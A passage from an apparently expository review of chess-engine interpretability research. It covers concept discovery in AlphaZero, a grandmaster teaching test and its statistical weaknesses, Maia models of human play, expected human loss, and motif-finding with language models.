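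An exact repetition is still possible because version 14.1 and its source code remain available. Newer builds no longer have the "Use NNUE" option, which switched between the evaluations. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), one user still saw the option after the change, but only because his chess interface had saved the old settings.

To repeat the study with a current network, a researcher has to run the hand-crafted evaluation from an old version of Stockfish alongside it and convert both scores to a common scale, because the meaning of a centipawn has changed. The network has also improved since 2020, while the old formula has not. According to its notes, version 19 gained up to 44 Elo over version 18, which had gained up to 46 over version 17. A larger share of the disagreements should therefore now come from errors by the formula rather than weaknesses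 in the network.

The probes would also need a new baseline. Stockfish's developers added "Threat Inputs" to the network's first layer in version 18, according to the release notes. If these inputs describe which pieces attack each other, a linear probe may read much of the threats term, and perhaps parts of king safety, directly from the inputs. A high score in the first hidden layer would then be weaker evidence of what the network had learned than the same score in version 14.1.

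## AlphaZero against an earlier version of itself

Stockfish's two evaluations had such different origins that they could disagree for many reasons. Two versions of AlphaZero from the same training run have the same design, input and way of learning, so if they choose different moves, the cause is the later version's extra training.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used such disagreements to look for chess knowledge that machines have and people don't. They call this M − H, where M is what machines know and H is what people know. Probes for human concepts, such as material, can only explore the overlap between M and H. The paper's example of M − H comes from Go. In the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised Lee and the commentators with move 37, which proved exceptionally strong.

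The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant to it. They represent each concept as a sparse concept vector in the activations of one of the network's layers. This assumes that AlphaZero stores its concepts linearly, and the researchers accept that they may miss any stored another way.

### What the older version had not learned

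The researchers went through AlphaZero's games and kept the positions where two versions, 75 Elo points apart, gave their highest policy probability to different moves. They found 3,974 such positions in 1,308 games, or about three per game.

The preprint gives 0.68 as the stronger version's expected score for a 75-point lead. This looks like a mistake. The standard formula, which the Irish Chess Union also uses in its *Basic Rating Formulae*, gives

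1 / (1 + 10^(−75/400)) ≈ 0.61

An expected score of 0.68 would require a lead of about 131 points. The method only needs two versions that differ, so it works with either gap, but with a smaller gap the newer version is less likely to have learned something important.

The comparison uses the two policies without search, so the older version might still have found the newer version's move by looking ahead. Because the policy learns to imitate the search, some disagreements may be positions where the newer network immediately picks a move that the older one needed search to find.

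Schut and colleagues chose these positions because they expected ideas that AlphaZero learned late to be more complex. The AlphaZero study by McGrath and colleagues gives this some support, since the network's value reflected material before king safety. But a late idea need not be new to people, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The two questions are separate:

| | People know the idea | People do not know it |
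|---|---|---|
| Both versions learned it | No disagreement | No disagreement, so the method misses it |
| Only the newer version learned it | Disagreement, but nothing new to people | Disagreement, and machine-only knowledge |

An endgame technique could fall into the lower left cell if it rarely arises in self-play, even if every textbook explains it. The upper right cell is also a problem because AlphaZero, which never saw a human game, may have formed some judgments early in training that no person shares. Both versions would then agree on them, and the disagreement filter would discard the positions the researchers wanted.

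### Where in the network to look

To choose the layers, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. They ran 17,184 positions from each set of games through AlphaZero's network and stacked the activations at each layer into a matrix, with one row per position. They used the rank of each matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary, as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts.

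| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19, the last main layer | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 23, in the policy output | 6,544 | 6,771 |

The rank is about 5% higher for AlphaZero's games at layer 19 and 3% higher at layer 23, so the researchers searched these two layers. Because the input ranks are almost the same, they infer that something other than more varied positions explains the difference.

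That inference is doubtful. The rank of the input depends mostly on which pieces appear on which squares in the collection, and hardly at all on how they combine. Two collections could have the same placements of individual pieces, and so the same input rank, even if the first had far more combinations of rook and queen. A network that computes relations between pieces would then produce more varied activations for the first collection. AlphaZero's games may simply reach kinds of position that grandmasters' games don't.

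### From a search tree to a concept vector

A search tree contains many continuations of the same position, called rollouts. Schut and colleagues take the rollout that AlphaZero prefers and an inferior one, which has a lower value or fewer visits. They run the positions along both lines through the network. At depth *t*, the preferred line produces the activations z⁺_t and the inferior line z⁻_t. The researchers then look for the vector *v* that solves this problem:

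minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_n|

subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every depth t ≤ T

The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. The constraints require the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the inferior one at every step. The first line of the problem selects the vector with the smallest total weight among those that meet this condition, which keeps it sparse for the same reason as the L1 penalty on a probe. The problem uses AlphaZero's own preference between the two lines in place of human labels.

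A vector of zeros is a useless solution to the problem as written, since it meets every constraint and has the smallest possible weight. A working calculation must exclude it, for example by requiring the left side to exceed the right by at least 1.

The invented example below uses this margin, a layer with only three activations, and lines of two steps. The table shows how much higher each activation is in the preferred line.

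| Depth | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

If only depth 1 counted, the solution would be v = (0, 0, 0.5), because the third activation differs most and a weight of 0.5 is enough to satisfy the constraint. But that vector gives −0.5 at depth 2, which means the concept would be weaker there in the preferred line. With both constraints, the solution is v = (1, 0, 0), because only the first activation is higher in the preferred line at both depths.

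The researchers call this kind of concept dynamic because, like a plan, it appears over a sequence of positions. The bishop pair, by contrast, is static, because a single position is enough to tell whether a player has it.

AlphaZero may also prefer a line because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece. The concept is then weaker in the preferred line, so the researchers reverse the inequality. They leave out pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero's preference between them may be arbitrary. For a concept that matters only to one player, they apply the constraint at every second depth.

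A single inferior line rules out few vectors, so Schut and colleagues add more inferior lines, which follow the preferred line for at least one move before branching off. Each added line brings more constraints. The latest branch comes five steps before the end of the preferred line, so there is still something to compare. The extra constraints should reduce noise and make a vector less likely to mix several unrelated ideas.

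Finding a vector proves very little. A vector at layer 19 has 16,384 entries, and a handful of rollouts supplies far fewer constraints. As long as the differences between the lines are linearly independent, some vector will satisfy all the constraints, even if someone chose the "preferred" line at random. Schut and colleagues expect many of their vectors to represent familiar ideas or to apply only to the position they came from.

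Schut and colleagues also tried the method on labelled concepts, to see whether it could recover known ones. For a static concept, each position that contains it can supply a constraint of the form v · z ≥ 0. The Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* lists the labels: the presence of particular pieces, Stockfish's terms, the themes of the Strategic Test Suite, and openings. The researchers report that the method found good vectors from few examples. This shows that the calculation works when the constraints are about a real concept, but in the search for new concepts, nobody knows in advance whether they are.

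### A weaker network as the student

If a vector represents a piece of knowledge, examples of that knowledge should help a player who lacks it. Schut and colleagues first tested this on a weaker network.

For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the same vector satisfies the constraints for AlphaZero's preferred line and an inferior one. They divided the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. The fully trained network served as the teacher. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, and the researchers measured what it already knew by its agreement with the teacher:

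overlap = test positions where both have the same top move / all test positions

They took the latest version with an overlap below 0.2. It could play chess, but it chose the teacher's move in fewer than one in five of these positions. They then trained it to minimize

sum over the training prototypes of KL(π_teacher, π_student)

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so this training moves the student's policy closer to the teacher's. Afterwards, the researchers measured the overlap again on the test prototypes, which the student had not been trained on.

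Lessons from a much stronger player might help whatever their subject, so Schut and colleagues also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, with the same teacher, as a control. These students improved much less. In the plotted examples, the student is the version from 16,000 training steps. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it agreed with the teacher as often as versions with between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play.

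The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors and is much stricter than the other filter. Because it has a control, it also provides the best evidence that the surviving vectors pick out something useful.

However, the students that trained on prototypes also did better on random test positions than those that trained on random positions. The prototypes may therefore be better training positions in general, perhaps because they are harder or have a clearer best move, and a student could improve by training on them without learning a specific concept.

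McGrath and colleagues could detect many human concepts in AlphaZero only after about 32,000 training steps. If the step counts of the two studies are comparable, a student taken at 16,000 steps still lacked much ordinary chess knowledge and might have learned some of it from the prototypes.

### Comparing with human games

The second filter tests whether a concept is new to people. Schut and colleagues return to the activations for the two collections of games. With a singular value decomposition, they find for each collection a set of perpendicular directions that describe how its activations vary. They then try to rebuild the concept vector from *k* of these directions and compare the errors:

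novelty = error with *k* human directions − error with *k* AlphaZero directions

The error is the squared length of the part of the vector that the directions cannot reproduce. If the human directions leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.25, the novelty score is 0.05. Both sets contain the same number of directions, *k*, because the higher rank of AlphaZero's games would otherwise give them an advantage. The researchers accept a vector only if its score is positive for every *k* they try.

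The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty score doesn't establish that a concept is new. The researchers derived the vectors from AlphaZero's games, so it isn't surprising that directions from those games usually reproduce them better. Nearly three quarters of the vectors passed, and the rule requires no minimum margin. A vector for a well-known idea might also pass if it came from the same games. Running known concepts through the filter would show how often this happens.

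The filter can also reject ideas that are new. It uses only AlphaZero's activations for the positions grandmasters reached, not what the grandmasters were thinking. If a grandmaster overlooks a brilliant resource but AlphaZero's network detects it, the corresponding direction appears among the "human" ones. A game collection also leaves out ideas that people know but seldom play, such as those from analysis or unfashionable openings. A model of human play could test more directly whether people would find a particular move.

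### One concept, two positions

The study's main example begins with AlphaZero's choice for White's ninth move, 9.Bg5, which puts a bishop on g5. The grandmaster who saw this puzzle preferred 9.Be3, which develops the same bishop to a natural square and supports the center. AlphaZero's move attacks nothing that Black has to defend, and if Black advances a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

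AlphaZero's main line shows why this might matter. Once the pawn is on h6 and the bishop on e3, Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black's other knight moves to g4 (12...Ng4), opening a diagonal for the bishop behind it to attack the queen. White takes the knight with a pawn, lets the bishop capture the queen, and recaptures. In all, White loses a queen and a knight, worth 12 points by the conventional count, and Black loses two knights, a bishop and a pawn, worth 10.

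According to Schut and colleagues, White is nevertheless better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. With the pawn on h7, the same sacrifice would lose. The Lichess post compares the two positions and reaches a similar conclusion, but adds a more ordinary reason for 9.Bg5. After 9.Be3, Black can exchange one knight on f3, move the other out of the way and advance the f-pawn with a good position. That advance is weaker with a pawn on h6. This second reason may be just as important, since Black can avoid the queen sacrifice by not playing 12...Ng4.

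The second puzzle for the same concept begins with 21.Qd2, another quiet move. Five moves later, White offers the b-pawn even though White's king is behind it on b1. This goes against the usual advice to keep both the pawn and the king's shelter, but White gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black.

Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by placing the pieces better. They admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two positions share or what makes this a distinct concept. Their description would also fit many strong moves unrelated to these puzzles, so a player could not easily use it to decide whether a new position belongs to the concept, although the vector gives a definite answer.

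The researchers also built a graph that connects the new vectors with vectors for labeled concepts. The strength of a connection depends on how closely two concepts are related and how often they occur together. This concept has positive connections in both directions with recaptures. Its connection to White's space is positive, but the connection from space back to the concept is negative. The researchers explain that a plan to gain space is easier to carry out when White has little to begin with.

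This fits the second puzzle, but the explanation came after the result. If the incoming connection had been positive, one could have said that the plan builds on a space advantage. The graph also has the same limit as a supervised probe, because it can relate the new vector only to concepts already on the researchers' list.

### The test with four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues gave the puzzles to four grandmasters to test whether people can learn machine-only knowledge. All four were in the top 0.004% of ranked players and held or had held a world championship title. According to the Lichess post, they were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published results do not show which player got which score.

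In the test's three phases, each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe any of the concepts. They compare this to how chess teachers set puzzles on a theme and let students find the pattern.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. That makes 12 or 16 puzzles per phase, or 36 to 48 in all if the puzzles of the second phase count again. The preprint reports the scores as percentages. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, gives the number of puzzles:

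| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in puzzles | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 | 0 → 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 | 33 → 58 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 | 25 → 42 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 1 | 38 → 44 |

The two sets of figures agree except for the fourth grandmaster's final score. The journal version gives seven out of 15, which is 47%, whereas the preprint's 44% corresponds to seven out of 16. The journal version still prints the preprint's gain of 6%. In either case, this grandmaster solved one more puzzle than before.

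Together, the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 51 after them. The gain of 11 puzzles across 13 concepts averages 0.85 per concept. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. On the concept behind 9.Bg5, the grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before the lessons and two of four after them.

### How much the gains can support

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 with a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error is too small to be right. The gain for each concept is a whole number. If eight gains are positive, three are zero, two are negative and the total is 11, the gains vary least when five are 2, three are 1, three are 0 and two are −1. The standard error is then about 0.32, and any other combination makes it larger.

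With a standard error of 0.32, the average gain is 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven. In this most favorable case, a gain this far from zero would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The calculation also treats the 13 concepts as independent, although each grandmaster contributed three or four of them. Counting people instead of concepts gives even weaker evidence, because all four participants would improve one time in 16 if each were equally likely to improve or get worse. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and ask for a larger one.

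The test's lack of a control group is a bigger problem than chance, because even a real improvement could have several causes. In the second phase, each grandmaster studied a dozen or more solutions in which AlphaZero had avoided the obvious move. Anyone would learn from this that the obvious move is probably wrong and that a strange, quiet one deserves a second look. That habit would raise a grandmaster's score in the last phase even if he hadn't understood any particular concept.

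Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but reply that top players always look for unobvious ideas and are therefore harder to influence. This is reasonable for tournament play, where most positions don't contain a surprise. But the puzzles came from positions where even an earlier AlphaZero preferred a different move, and a player who realizes this has useful information. The student network's lessons were compared with equally long lessons from random positions, but the grandmasters had no such control. Another control would be to have grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions for two concepts and then test them on four. If their scores rose as much on the two untaught concepts as on the two taught ones, the lessons would have taught a general habit.

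The grandmasters had seen the solutions to the first set of puzzles, so the puzzles after the lessons had to be different. The researchers assigned puzzles to the phases at random, which prevents a systematic difference in difficulty. But with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one or two easy ones can account for an entire gain. Each grandmaster also received a different set of concepts, so the table cannot show who learned best or which concepts are easiest to learn.

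A further problem is that an answer counts as correct only if it matches AlphaZero's move. If AlphaZero's move gives White an expected score of 0.70 and the grandmaster's gives 0.69, the grandmaster gets no credit for an excellent move. More correct answers therefore show closer agreement with AlphaZero, which is a little different from better chess. Using a separate engine to calculate how much expected score each answer gives up would measure the quality of the moves directly.

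Another objection in the Lichess post is that strong players often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject it because they miss one move in the calculation that follows. Every grandmaster knows that provoking a pawn move can be useful. To see the full point of doing so in the 9.Bg5 puzzle, the player also has to foresee a queen sacrifice four moves later and judge the resulting position correctly. The grandmaster who played 9.Be3 may have known the concept but failed to calculate the line.

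The grandmasters' comments partly answer this. They called some of the ideas new, and one described the pawn advance in the second puzzle as "not natural", which suggests that they would not have considered those moves. But these comments were about individual moves and plans, and a player can admire a plan without learning to recognize other positions where it applies. The only evidence that the grandmasters learned to do this is their improvement on new puzzles, which amounts to 11 puzzles.

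Other researchers cannot repeat the whole study because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the grandmasters' individual answers are private. Schut and colleagues did publish all the prototypes they used in the human test, so anyone can check AlphaZero's solutions with a current engine, or give the same puzzles to a new group of players and include the missing controls.

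## Engines against models of human play

Schut and colleagues judged whether a concept was new to people by comparing AlphaZero's activations for two collections of games. A more direct check is to predict which moves people would play in a position and see whether the engine's move is among them. Researchers have trained networks to make these predictions since 2020, and any of them can serve as the reference evaluator in disagreement mining.

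### How Maia predicts human moves

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, which uses AlphaZero's network design but learns from games between people on Lichess. Its policy therefore estimates how likely a person is to play each move, not how good the move is. The researchers trained nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from the 1100s to the 1900s, on 12 million games each.

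The tests measured how often each program predicted the move a person had played in positions from new games. The researchers left out the first moves of each game, which many players know by heart, and all moves by players with less than 30 seconds left. Each Maia network did best with players near its own rating band, predicting 51–53% of their moves. The best Leela version reached 46% and the best Stockfish version 41%.

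Weakening an engine doesn't make it play more like a human. Among versions of Stockfish limited to searching between 1 and 15 half-moves ahead, the strongest predicted human moves best at almost every rating, even for players they would easily beat. Adding ten simulations of tree search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as input. The separate networks were often inconsistent, so one might choose the right move, the next a wrong one, and the one after that the right one again. The probability of the best move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions in Maia-2, compared with only about 1% in the original Maia.

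The newest version, Maia-3, was introduced in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). It is a transformer with one token per square, like the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied. Its input includes the current position and the seven before it, while Allie, the strongest earlier model, takes a list of the game's moves. *Chessformer* reports results for several models on the same 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes.

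| Model | Parameters | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (network closest to the player's rating) | 92 million in all nine networks | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

People don't always play the same move in the same position, so even a perfect model would often predict the wrong move. Monroe and colleagues suggest that accuracy levels off at around 50% for weak and average players, whose moves are easy to model but inconsistent. Strong players are more consistent but harder to model, and Maia-3 improved most at predicting their moves.

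A reference evaluator needs accurate probabilities, so that people play the moves it gives a 5% probability about one time in 20. It doesn't have to predict every move correctly.

### Expected human loss

In tests by McIlroy-Young and colleagues, the strongest Leela and the 1900-rated Maia chose different moves in 37% of positions. Many positions have several good moves, so a plain list of disagreements between an engine and a human model would include many where little is at stake.

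The expected human loss measures how much a disagreement matters:

loss = V(best move) − Σ p(m) × V(m)

Here V(m) is the engine's value for the position after move *m*, expressed as a win chance, and p(m) is the probability that a person of a given rating plays that move. Take an invented position with three plausible moves:

| Move | Probability that a person plays it | Engine's win chance | Product |
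|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.350 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.120 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.031 |

The products add up to 0.501, so the loss is 0.62 − 0.501 = 0.119. Players of this rating would lose about 12 percentage points of win chance on average. McIlroy-Young and colleagues call a move a blunder if it lowers the win chance by at least 10 points. A and B are both blunders by that rule, and 95% of these players would make one of them.

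The loss doesn't change much if the human model is slightly wrong. If the true probability of move C were 0.15, with the rest divided between A and B in the same proportion as before, the loss would still be about 0.106. But three times as many people would find the move than the model predicts, which would greatly weaken any claim that people don't know the idea.

Models of human play are also less reliable in the positions that produce large losses, because they predict bad moves less accurately than good ones. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried forecasting blunders with their move predictors, but networks they trained specifically for that task did far better. The best one was 71.7% accurate on a set with equal numbers of blunders and other moves. Maia's move probabilities therefore miss some of what makes a position easy to get wrong.

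### Comparing ratings

A large loss at one rating usually has an ordinary explanation, such as a tactic that beginners overlook. A researcher can filter out these cases by calculating the loss at several ratings. In this invented comparison, both positions have the same three move values as before, and A and B always split the remaining probability in the same ratio.

| | Rating 1100 | Rating 1500 | Rating 2000 |
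|---|---|---|---|
| First position: probability of the best move | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| First position: expected loss | 0.119 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Second position: probability of the best move | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Second position: expected loss | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.120 |

In the first position, players learn to find the move as they improve. Tang and colleagues call a position "transitional" if the model predicts that players up to some rating will choose a worse move and higher-rated players will choose the best one. About 22% of positions are transitional for Maia-2, compared with 17% for the original Maia. These positions are useful for teaching because they show what players at the next level have learned.

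In the second position, players at every modeled rating miss the move. A researcher looking for knowledge that only machines have would start with positions like this one. Comparing ratings works better with Maia-2 or Maia-3 than with the original Maia, whose separate networks for each rating level may differ by chance.

"Every modeled rating" doesn't mean every human player. Maia-2 puts everyone above 2000 into a single group, so a move that it considers unlikely for that group may still be routine for a grandmaster. Maia-3 represents a rating *k* as a mixture of two learned vectors:

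e_k = (1 − k/5000) × e_weak + (k/5000) × e_strong

The formula can produce a prediction for a rating of 4000, but it would be an extrapolation and not evidence about people, because no person plays at that level.

Data from the highest ratings needs careful filtering. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, found that engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking Lichess's rules made up 76–98% of the unfiltered data above a rating of 3000. A model trained on those games would learn engine moves as human ones, and some of the most interesting disagreements between the model and the engine would disappear.

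### Does the engine's value apply to people?

Move C is worth 0.62 only to a player who can follow it up. McIlroy-Young and colleagues partly allow for this by converting centipawns to win chances based on how often Lichess players won from positions with the same score. But their conversion treats a simple position and a difficult one alike if the engine gives both the same score.

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, tried to measure this difficulty. The study used Stockfish to analyze about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. At each half-move of the engine's best line, Barthelemy takes the gap Δ between the best and second-best moves and assumes that a player finds the best one with probability

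p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

Δ₀ stands for skill and is 10 centipawns for an expert, 50 for an intermediate player and 100 for a beginner. The entropy of the line is the sum of −log₂ p over eight half-moves. If every gap is 50 centipawns, a beginner finds each half-move with probability 0.62, and the entropy is about 5.5 bits, or a 2% chance of finding the whole line. For an expert, the entropy is less than 0.1 bits.

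Barthelemy treats 4 bits as roughly the limit of what people can manage. With the beginner setting, average entropy stays between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game. With the expert setting, it starts at around 4 bits and soon falls, and high values occur mainly in positions within a pawn of equality, which make up about 64% of all positions. Barthelemy concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for anyone but experts.

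The conclusion is plausible, but the study doesn't test it on weaker players. The main results come from games at a world championship, and beginners are represented only by a value of Δ₀. Entropy also differs from difficulty. If two moves are equally good, the formula adds a full bit, although a player loses nothing by choosing either. If one move is far better than the rest, the formula works only if nearly everyone finds that move. They often do, as with an obvious recapture, but not when the best move is a brilliant one that everyone misses. The expected human loss handles both cases better because it combines predictions of what people play with how much each move loses.

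*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026), a preprint, directly measures human results in 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish 18 puts within 10 centipawns of equality. Lichess players reached these positions 16.1 million times in the October 2025 games that Park sampled. For each game, Park predicted White's score from the ratings and the time control, then subtracted the prediction from the actual result. A position's skew is the average of these differences.

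To check that the skews weren't due to chance, Park divided the accounts at random into two groups and kept only games between members of the same group. Among positions from the same opening family, the skew in one group predicted the skew in the other with a slope of 0.69. A slope of 1 would mean that the skews carried over in full, and a slope of 0 would mean that they were noise. When Park compared October 2025 with June 2026, using all the games from both samples, the slope was 0.90.

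The skews are real but mostly small, with a median of about 2 percentage points of White's score. In 71 positions, the skew was at least 5 percentage points in the same direction in both groups. A skew of that size is worth about as much as a 50-point rating advantage. Only four positions reached 10 percentage points. Some of the 71 are sharp gambits, but others are quiet positions with no apparent tactic.

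The side that scores worse than expected also thinks longer. In the strongly skewed positions, it spent 4.2 seconds on its next move, compared with 2.5 seconds for the favored side, after adjustment for the time control and move number. In similar positions with little skew, players spent 3.2 seconds. The favored side was faster than normal, which may mean that it was playing prepared moves. Park acknowledges that the data cannot separate the difficulty of a position from the knowledge of the players who choose it.

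If errors of this size are typical, an expected loss of 0.119 in engine values would usually still be a loss in human results, while a loss of 0.03 might not. The errors could be larger in complicated middlegames, which Park did not study.

### Missing calculation or missing concept

A player may miss move C by not calculating far enough, or by reaching the final position and failing to see why it is good. Both cases produce the same expected loss, but only the second suggests a missing concept. Some moves require both, as AlphaZero's 9.Bg5 in the grandmaster study may have done. Further evidence could help to tell them apart:

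| Test | Result if calculation is missing | Result if a concept is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Give players more time | Many more of them find the move | Few more of them find it |
| Let an engine search to increasing depths | The advantage appears at the end of a short forced line | The advantage appears only after a long search, with no forced line |
| Show players the final position of the main line | They judge it correctly | They misjudge it |

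The last test is the most direct because it removes the need to calculate. The first could use existing Lichess games, which include both blitz and slower rapid games. A researcher would need to train the same network design separately on each kind. Maia-2 learned from rapid games and Maia-3 from blitz, but the two networks also differ in design, so comparing them would not be enough.

Carlson's Matilda takes Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, adds Stockfish's evaluation of each, and learns to adjust their probabilities. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised move-prediction accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. The improvement was greatest where the move Maia-3 rated most likely failed tactically and the player avoided it. Carlson interprets this as a sign that the players were calculating.

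The players may also have recognized the danger without calculating, since Matilda's only inputs are the engine's evaluation and the move. Matilda's gains were much smaller below 2800, but in that range Carlson added engine evaluations only for rapid games, which made up about 6% of the data above 2500. The smaller gains therefore don't show that weaker players calculate less.

Players may also fail to consider a move at all. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) looked for known human biases of this kind, such as a preference for advancing over retreating. In games against Stockfish, a team played moves from either Maia or Leela, chosen at random. When the two disagreed, Maia more often suggested captures and checks, while Leela more often suggested moves that stayed on one side of the board. The evidence for a bias against retreating was mixed. A player who overlooks a quiet move because of such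 a bias may understand it at once when someone points it out.

### From disagreements to new concepts

*Modeling the Centaur* comes closest to extracting concepts from disagreements between an engine and a model of human play, but it only counted types of move that the researchers had chosen in advance, so it has the same limit as a supervised probe. The papers on Maia, Maia-2 and Maia-3 measure how well the models predict human moves and do not use their disagreements with an engine to find new concepts. The literature review in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) covers both models of human play and concepts extracted from AlphaZero and Leela, but names no work that extracts concepts from such disagreements.

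The necessary models are available. Monroe and colleagues used their Chessformer design for both Maia-3 and a Leela network that learned from engine games. Comparing these two would avoid many of the design differences that complicate comparing Maia with Stockfish, although the Leela network is more than twice as large as Maia-3. A researcher could rank positions by expected human loss, keep those where the loss stays high at every rating, and look for features they have in common.

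Having the engine evaluate only the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranks as most likely would save time, and in Carlson's data those moves included the human move in at least 99.7% of cases. But the researcher would have to add the engine's best move if it was not on the list, because the search is meant to find moves that people hardly ever play.

### What people play and what they understand

A model of human moves captures what people play, which is only part of what they understand. A player may see move C and reject it as too risky, or know the idea but not have time to check it in a blitz game. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) similarly notes that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind a move.

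The models also use information that has little to do with how good a move is. Adding the seven previous positions raised the accuracy of a small version of Maia-3 from 54.0% to 55.4%. The best move rarely depends on how the position arose, but earlier moves can reveal a player's plans and weaknesses. In Maia-2, changing only the opponent's rating changed the predicted move in up to 6% of positions.

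Probes show a similar gap inside the network. Tang and colleagues found that they could predict Stockfish's evaluation from Maia-2's activations more accurately when they set the player's rating higher. Predictions were even more accurate from the layers before the network takes ratings into account. Maia-2 therefore seems to compute a better evaluation than it needs to imitate a weak player, so a bad predicted move does not mean that the network lacks the relevant knowledge.

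A rating band also contains many players, so a move's probability is an average over them. If move C has a probability of 5%, every player might find it one time in 20, or one player in 20 might know the idea and play it every time. In the second case, the idea is already part of human chess, even though it isn't visible in the average. Individual players' games could show which explanation is right.

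Researchers can still use a human model as a filter despite this objection. If people at some rating regularly play a move, humans can clearly find it, and the researcher can usually set the position aside. If people almost never play it, the model doesn't show why. The researcher could then give strong players unlimited time and ask which moves they considered and why they rejected the ones they didn't choose. If most of them considered the move but rejected it because they feared a counterattack, the researcher should study how the engine and the players evaluate that counterattack.

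## Turning a disagreement into a concept that can be tested

A model of human play can help a researcher find thousands of positions where people almost never choose the engine's move, but it doesn't identify what those positions have in common. The researcher has to name that concept before training a probe for it. In most studies so far, researchers have relied solely on a chess player looking at diagrams to do this.

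Even a strong player may not find a usable name for a concept. In one of the puzzles for the grandmasters, AlphaZero pulls its queen back from a promising attack to regroup on the other side of the board. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes the concept behind this move as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and acknowledges that such labels oversimplify. Nobody could compute whether a new position fits that description, so it can't be used to train a probe.

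In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) have language models name the concepts and require each name to come with a program that checks for that concept.

### Motifs as short programs

Press and Golubev use the word motif for a feature that a position either has or lacks. Each motif is a short Python function that takes a position and returns true or false, so it could serve directly as the label function for a yes-or-no probe. Their method, BinProp (short for "binary properties"), finds motifs iteratively.

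The loop works with 200,000 positions from strong players' games on Lichess. In half of them, Stockfish 18 gives the player to move an advantage of 125 to 250 centipawns, and in the other half a disadvantage of the same size. A language model proposes a motif *f*, and the loop calculates

Δ(f) = share of winning positions where f is true − share of losing positions where f is true

For example, the player to move has more material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so Δ is 56 percentage points. The loop discards any motif with a Δ of 1 point or less. With 100,000 positions in each half, a difference of 1 point is more than four standard errors from zero, so it is almost certainly real. But a motif that weak is of little use for judging any single position.

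The loop also rejects a new motif if more than 70% of the winning positions where it is true already satisfy another motif on the list, unless the new one has the larger Δ and can replace the old one. One proposed motif was a surplus of pieces other than pawns. It was true in 10,870 winning positions, and the player to move was ahead in material in all of them. Its Δ was also much smaller, so the loop rejected it and sent the reason to the language model.

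Eight language models made 100 proposals each, and the loop kept 192 motifs in all. Most are familiar, such as a material lead, the bishop pair or a dangerous passed pawn. A few are odd, including one that counts material only on the 16 central squares.

Of the 20 motifs that Anthropic's model Fable 5 found, 19 combine more than one idea. For instance, one is true if the opponent has a badly placed bishop, if three secure pawns cramp the opponent, or if the queens are off and the player has a pawn majority far from the enemy king. A researcher can test the program for this motif, but it hardly counts as one concept.

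### Nearby negatives

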